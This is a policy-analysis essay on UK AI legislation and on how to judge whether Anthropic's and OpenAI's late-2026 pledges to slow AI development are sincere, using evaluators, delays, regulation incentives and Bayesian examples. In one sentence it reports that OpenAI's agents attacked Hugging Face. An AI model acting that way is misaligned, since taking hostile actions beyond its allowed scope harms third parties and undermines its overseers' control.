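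Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reported in March 2026 that the UK government had still not published a draft of its AI bill, expected at the end of 2024, or a consultation expected in autumn 2025. There was still no bill in mid-September, after Andy Burnham had become prime minister, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence, but bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support.

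In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the UK government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, the AI minister promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The government itself decides whether a law is necessary, so it could keep this conditional commitment without ever passing one on frontier AI.

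On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to inspect a model or stop its release. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and for a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, which tests models only with the companies' cooperation (Society for Computers & Law, *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The report does not oblige ministers to do any of this.

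Prime Minister Andy Burnham, answering questions from senior MPs on 30 November, said that humans must remain in control of AI (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He set out four principles: control, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. He wanted the principles to start a conversation about "global guardrails" that would continue during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

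The Prime Minister's Office statement that day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), commits the government to legislation on cyber security and to diplomacy on frontier AI. It says the government "will pass" the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services and data centres. It names no bill on frontier AI. There, Burnham is "calling for" an international agreement, has "asked" companies to be transparent, and is "offering" them the institute's help with testing.

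British courts are unlikely to enforce the manifesto promise. In 2008 the High Court rejected a claim that the government had to hold a referendum it had promised on a European treaty, because it considered this a matter for politics and Parliament. An election promise is made to the whole country, unlike the health authority's promise to Pamela Coughlan.

The absence of a bill is more informative in Britain than in the United States, because a British government with a large majority can normally pass the bills it treats as priorities, while an American president who sincerely wants a law may fail to get it through Congress. After more than two years without even a draft, it is reasonable to conclude that Labour has given this bill a low priority or cannot agree on its contents. Burnham may have changed that, since he has described the situation as a "dangerous tipping point" and now chairs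 a cabinet committee on AI. Whether the next King's Speech includes a frontier AI bill will be better evidence of a change than his principles are.

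## How to read diverging statements

On 30 November 2026, the day Burnham set out his four principles, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays about limiting AI. Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model. But the company's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, after it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Earlier in November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. People who read only the essay would expect Anthropic to slow down, while its new investors might expect the opposite.

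### Six explanations for a divergence

People usually explain such a gap in one of six ways, and each explanation predicts some evidence that the others don't.

| Explanation | What it claims | Evidence that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | The speaker knows the statement is false or doesn't mean to keep it | Internal documents from the same weeks contradict it |
| Marketing | The speaker warns of danger because it makes the product look powerful | The warnings stop when they start to put customers off |
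| Pursuit of favourable regulation | The speaker wants rules that hurt competitors more | The speaker drops its support when an amendment shifts the burden onto itself |
| Internal disagreement | People in the company believe different things | Messages vary with the speaker, and each speaker tells every audience the same thing |
| A sincere wish to slow only if rivals do | The speaker would slow down if it didn't lose by it | The company slows when rivals verifiably slow, and pays for ways to verify it |
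| Changed beliefs | The speaker learned something | A dated event comes before the change, and the speaker openly withdraws the old position |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. An executive can believe a warning and also notice that it helps sell the product, so proof of a commercial benefit rarely shows whether the warning is sincere.

People often cite a statement's timing as evidence that it is marketing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Amodei's September essay on slowing AI came ten days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, and his November essay eleven days after the listing. This timing is weak evidence, because most days that autumn were just as close to a company event. Anthropic had at least four launches or financing events, on 22 September, 26 October, 9 November and 19 November. Of the 91 days from 1 September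 to 30 November, 70 were within eleven days of one of them, so an essay published on a random day had a 77% chance of fitting the pattern.

Disagreement within Anthropic explains some of the differences between its people's statements. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) cites reporting that some employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, a view that Amodei, the chief executive, has rejected. But disagreement among staff can't explain why Amodei himself calls for a slowdown and takes the company public in the same autumn.

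Part of Amodei's record is consistent with a change in his beliefs. In September he said he had taken his new position because, in the preceding months, AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But he has not changed his mind about stopping altogether. In 2024 he called a pause the "most extreme" version of an extreme position, and in November 2026 he still thought it "infeasible and undesirable".

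### Hype, capture and playing to two audiences

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks it is clearly false that AI companies warn of extinction to raise their share prices or to have their competitors banned. He argues that if they had invented the danger, experts with no stake in the companies should be less worried than the companies' own experts, but he finds the two groups equally worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Some people also gave up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

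Alexander also points out that the leaders were worried before they had AI companies to promote. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

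This is good evidence that the leaders did not make up the danger for investors, but much weaker evidence about what they will do. Altman has feared superintelligence since at least 2015, and has since both recommended licences for powerful models and called prior approval "disastrous". Someone can sincerely fear AI and still exaggerate how much their company will give up to make it safe.

Alexander's evidence doesn't address a charge from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (June 2026), the group argued that Anthropic and OpenAI write vaguely on purpose so that worried readers see concern and investors see growth. News outlets had reported that Anthropic wanted a global pause, but the company had written only that it would be good to have the option. When asked on CNN whether Anthropic wanted the industry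 to slow down or pause, co-founder Jack Clark began by saying that the company had built powerful technology and was "going to keep building it."

ControlAI described the June statements accurately, and in Farrell and Gibbons' model a sender with two audiences can indeed do best by saying nothing definite. But ControlAI also predicted that the companies' behavior would change little. By December that prediction looked too strong, because Amodei had explicitly asked for a slowdown and Anthropic had announced a delay specified in months. ControlAI could fairly reply that METR had meanwhile found that Anthropic was speeding up.

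Critics of regulatory capture focus on whom the rules would burden. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil. He argued that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let the incumbents "close the club behind them", in the article's paraphrase. He also objected that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who would control it. The second objection would be a good one even if Amodei were sincere.

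Whether a rule burdens challengers more than large developers depends on the kind of rule. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion pays 0.1% of its revenue, while a challenger with $500 million pays 10%. But a compulsory wait before a new model can help with research most burdens the developer whose research benefits most from its own models. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the new law, which someone seeking protection would be unlikely to request. Anthropic's draft bill fits the capture explanation better than the essay does, because it would limit state rules.

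### "If they believed it, they would stop"

A common argument needs no evidence about dates or bills:

1. People who believed that their work might well kill everyone would stop doing it.
2. The leaders of AI companies have not stopped.
3. So they don't believe it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is true. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused or postponed some work, but both are still building more capable models. The first premise is the weak one, because it holds only if stopping would make the world safer.

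RogerDearnaley used numbers to illustrate the argument from competition in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose Anthropic's leaders think that advanced AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if another company does. By their estimate, stopping alone would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, so they could be terrified by the 20% and still carry on.

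The reply depends entirely on the second figure. A company that leaves the race may slow it down, since its rivals would have one less competitor to outrun. If the rivals used the extra time well enough to cut the risk to 15%, the same leaders ought to stop. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so he must believe that the benefits of Anthropic's participation outweigh the acceleration. Outsiders can't check that belief, and the people who hold it would lose a great deal of money if it were wrong. Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one, but if five companies each carry on because they think the other four are more reckless, at least four are mistaken.

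One objection to the argument from competition is that it can excuse anything. Because some rival might always do worse, a company could use the argument to justify releasing an untested model, dismissing its safety staff or lobbying against every law. A company's use of the argument is therefore not evidence that it is sincere.

The rejoinder succeeds against companies that offer only the reply. But a company that really believed the reply would have to accept some limits. It would go only as fast as it needed to keep up, so if it had a four-month lead, it could spend some of that time on safety. It would support rules that bind everyone, because these remove the reason to race. It would let outsiders verify its conduct, because rivals won't slow down for a company they can't check. It would also state in advance what would make it stop.

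Anthropic meets these conditions unevenly. It says it has given up part of its lead, and it has allowed some outsiders access. Its draft bill was weaker than one already before Congress. On the last condition, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In that passage, he named no test result or event that would change his mind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi saw no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice a problem in time.

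thezvi also repeats a question that Alexander had put to Amodei: would an indefinite pause be desirable if every relevant party joined it? Someone who races only because others do should answer yes. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states disappears if they pause too, but his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe, would remain. So he may want everyone to go more slowly without wanting everyone to stop. That is a coherent position, but the competition between companies can't be its whole justification.

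### A procedure for reading one statement

Arguments about what leaders believe seldom end. It is usually easier to work out what a statement commits somebody to, in six steps:

1. **Speaker.** Find out who is speaking and whether that person may decide the matter.
2. **Act and date.** Reduce the text to something that an outsider could see happen, or fail to happen, by a certain day. Use the original, since headlines often turn an option into a demand.
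3. **Exits.** Look for conditions, exceptions, words such as "hope" and "experiment", and any judgement that the speaker reserves for itself.
4. **Enforcement.** Ask who could compel the act or penalise its absence.
5. **Cost.** Estimate what the act costs a sincere speaker and what it would cost an insincere one.
6. **Verification.** Find someone who can check, who does not depend on the speaker, and who is free to publish the answer.

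Many statements fail at the second step. Musk's reply to Amodei's September essay was "Dario is right", which names no act. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk backed the argument without outlining any policy. Altman's reply on the same day named one act. He promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the access that employees have.

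### Anthropic's statements from September to December 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," where "we" means the whole industry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the plan: outside evaluators working within each company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. The release of Opus 5.5, a new flagship model, ten days later therefore did not contradict the essay, but it shows that the essay doesn't restrict its author much.

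On 30 November, Amodei described several measures that Anthropic was taking on its own. He called them first steps that "we hope to formalize over time", so they are current policies that the company hasn't promised to keep.

| Statement | What outsiders could look for | Way out | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders at work in the company with access like an employee's | Anthropic decides what they may see | The evaluators themselves |
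| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model begins in January instead of November | Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough | Evaluators, if they may report it |
| 14-day wait | No use of a new frontier model to improve later ones for two weeks after training | It is an experiment, and safety work is exempt | Evaluators, if they can see the computing logs |
| Pause in general releases | No new frontier model on general sale | Anthropic judges when its misuse detection has improved | Anyone |
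| "We would stop" | Nothing specific | Anthropic judges its own beliefs | Nobody |

As chief executive, Amodei can order everything in the table, and he or the board can reverse it. Nobody outside Anthropic could compel the company to keep any of it, although it could be liable for deception if its descriptions were false.

**The evaluators** matter most because they could verify the rest. In September Amodei wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with them by November. thezvi welcomed this but thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving the full access it had promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. That reason is believable, but a company with something to hide would give it too. Evaluators could partly make up for the missing access by publishing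 a list of the kinds of information they had requested but not received.

METR's report drew on such access. According to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches adds that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, that METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A range of 1.3 to 3 times covers everything from a company doing well to one making explosive progress, so "doubled" conveys more certainty than METR had.

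A sincere company and an insincere one could both have produced this finding, although it looks like evidence of hypocrisy. METR's visit ended on 29 October, seven weeks after the September essay, and METR compared Anthropic's pace with the previous year's. If Anthropic was already accelerating when Amodei called for a slowdown, that may be what alarmed him. An insincere company would also be less likely to invite researchers in and let them publish an awkward number, though the redactions somewhat weaken this point. A second measurement in 2027 would be much more informative, because it would show whether the pace had dropped after the company said it should.

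According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October listed among the risks to investors the company's decision to delay pretraining a new model by over a month to better protect the weights from theft. Anthropic also warned in the statement that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Five weeks later, Amodei publicly presented the delay as a higher standard of safety and added better alignment as a reason for it.

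Anthropic described the same fact to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership. The two descriptions are compatible, although Tech Trenches objects to the difference. The earlier one, to investors, makes the later one more credible, because buyers of the shares could sue over a false statement in the registration statement. A company that had invented the delay would have been foolish to put it there. Tech Trenches itself concludes that something did change.

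**The delay** is still hard to verify in detail. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and outsiders may not see the new one. Archimedes, another commenter on LessWrong, suggested that Anthropic may just have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone would probably expose a fake delay, now that Amodei had announced it so publicly. That is reasonable to expect in a company of thousands where a tenth of the staff signed a public letter on slowing AI down, but it doesn't confirm that the delay is real.

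Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up nearly half its lead. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since the middle of October. However, delaying one stage of one model doesn't stop Anthropic's other work. Even if all its progress had stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would have advanced 1.77 times as far over twelve months as in the year before, assuming it otherwise moved twice as fast (2 × 46 ÷ 52).

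Other sacrifices are easier to believe because many employees could contradict a false account of them. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. It also reports that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. That number is as consistent with systems that had been in a poor state as with diligence, and an outsider can't conclude much from it without knowing how serious the issues were.

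Constantin adds that weeks before the essay, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company's firmest remaining promises to delay appear to depend on this threshold. But in the passage announcing the delay, Amodei said Anthropic had undertaken it "proactively". An observer can learn more about a company's preferences from a voluntary delay than from one its policy requires, but has less assurance that the company will delay again.

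**The 14-day wait** is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* points out that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. The conditional explanation predicts this gap, but a company that only wanted credit for an easy gesture would also leave one.

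In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how long the waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers carry on working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two". If Gould and Bostock are roughly right, both waits would gain far less than that, and one can believe that Anthropic will observe its 14-day wait without believing that the wait will make much difference.

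### The inference in numbers

This example uses invented probabilities to show how much weight the essay and the delay should each carry. Anthropic counts as sincere if it would accept a serious commercial loss when safety required one, and an observer starts out thinking this is 50% likely. Because nearly every AI company now publishes warnings, the observer assumes that a sincere company would be 90% likely to publish such an essay and an insincere one 70% likely. By Bayes' rule, the essay raises the probability that Anthropic is sincere only from 50% to 56%.

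A delay is rarer. If half of sincere companies and a tenth of insincere ones would postpone training, a delay raises the probability that a company is sincere from 56% to 87%. But an insincere company might also benefit from a delay, because it pleases regulators or lets its engineers finish other work. If three tenths of insincere companies would delay, the probability rises only to 68%.

| Evidence | Sincere company | Insincere company | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
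|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% |
| Essay | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Essay, then a delay that rarely pays | 0.5 | 0.1 | 87% |
| Essay, then a delay that often pays | 0.5 | 0.3 | 68% |

In the arithmetic, the delay counts as separate evidence from the essay. This is generous, because a company that wants to publish an essay about slowing down has a reason to arrange something to announce in it. The October disclosure reduces this concern, because it shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before the essay appeared.

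The figure of 0.3 could also arise if a tenth of insincere companies would really delay and another fifth would falsely say they had. An outsider who sees only the announcement can't tell the two groups apart and must use 0.3. Someone who could confirm the delay would use 0.1 again, which gives 87%. In this example, independent verification adds 19 percentage points, more than three times as much as the essay does.

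### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on the day of the essay. The week before, they had dipped below $83, the price at which the company sold them. When the rise was still about 7%, Tech Trenches inferred that investors did not see six weeks as a cost.

One day's price isn't enough to tell why the shares rose, however, because several things happened at once. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The shares were up about 8% in early trading, so roughly half the rise came later. Prices also swing widely in a company's first weeks on the market, and investors who had read the registration statement already knew about the delay. If the essay did move the price, the cause may have been the news it added, such as the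 proposals for legislation, or relief that no security incident had caused the delay.

Even if investors did reward the delay, that would make it less informative only if Anthropic had expected the reward when it chose to delay. It made that choice by October, before it had a share price, and at that time it listed the effects of its safety measures among its risks. Lawyers put many improbable things in that list, so it doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic expected to lose money. It would be more worrying if the shares of AI companies reliably rose whenever one announced a delay, because insincere companies would then learn to announce delays. In that case, observers should move from the 87% in the example towards the 68%.

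### OpenAI's essay of the same day

Altman, Brockman and OpenAI all signed *People must remain in control of the future*, so it is OpenAI's official position. It was published a few hours after Amodei's essay, but it does not independently confirm what he wrote, because the two companies watch each other closely and answer the same critics.

The essay proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor a model. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" and said they could rise as confidence in safety grew. Tech Trenches notes that the essay contains no numerical threshold, no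 timetable and no body to enforce the limits, so it gives an outsider far less to check than Amodei's does.

In a more specific undertaking, OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and thinks that, used alongside other tests, it is the most promising basis for thresholds.

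Regular publication of perplexity scores would let outsiders see whether OpenAI's models were improving faster or more slowly. But the scores mean little unless every model is tested on the same text, since some texts are easier to predict than others and a model may have seen a text in training. The proposed limits concern how models compare with human intelligence, which perplexity doesn't directly measure. NDTV Profit gives no date for the first figures.

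OpenAI also wrote that it would prefer not to build superintelligence if doing so meant people losing control of their future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to this. Like Amodei's "we would stop", this leaves the company to judge whether the condition has been met. It is hard to imagine a developer saying the opposite, so the statement has a likelihood ratio very close to 1.

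The company's complaint about its rivals is more revealing. It says that it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September had a "real competitive cost". A developer that would slow down only if others did can be expected to say this and to be eager for inspections. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators suggests that it is such a developer. Altman described limits on intelligence as "not a natural position for me", which fits a change in his beliefs, but he has changed his position on regulation often enough that he may soon change it again.

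On the evidence to early December, Anthropic's statements are more informative than OpenAI's because Anthropic gave months, staff numbers and the length of a wait. OpenAI's strongest evidence is still what it stopped in August and September.

### What would change the reading by February 2027

Anthropic has said that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An insincere company would be unlikely to do that while Google and OpenAI keep releasing models, because it would lose more of its lead and a longer delay would be less novel to advertise. If pretraining starts on schedule, readers will learn little from a statement that Anthropic was satisfied unless it also publishes the security and alignment standard it required and the evidence that it met that standard, since any company that had decided to begin could say the same.

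The new Congress meets on 3 January. An Anthropic bill that lets states go further than federal law would be evidence against the capture explanation, while one that restores October's limits on the states would support it. The companies that signed the White House Accord are also meant to choose auditors and set minimum internal standards by the end of the month. A company that really wants its rivals held to the same rules should welcome demanding standards.

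Internal documents could matter more than any of this. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating both companies. Messages showing that Anthropic never had a November start date would be strong evidence of deceit, whatever it has published since. But such investigations seldom make documents public within a few months.

Evaluators could report sooner. In the example where an observer ended at 68%, suppose evaluators would publicly confirm a genuine delay six times out of ten and would never confirm a false one. Their confirmation would raise the estimate to 87%. If they had published nothing about it by the end of February, the estimate should fall to 52%, a little below the estimate based on the essay alone.
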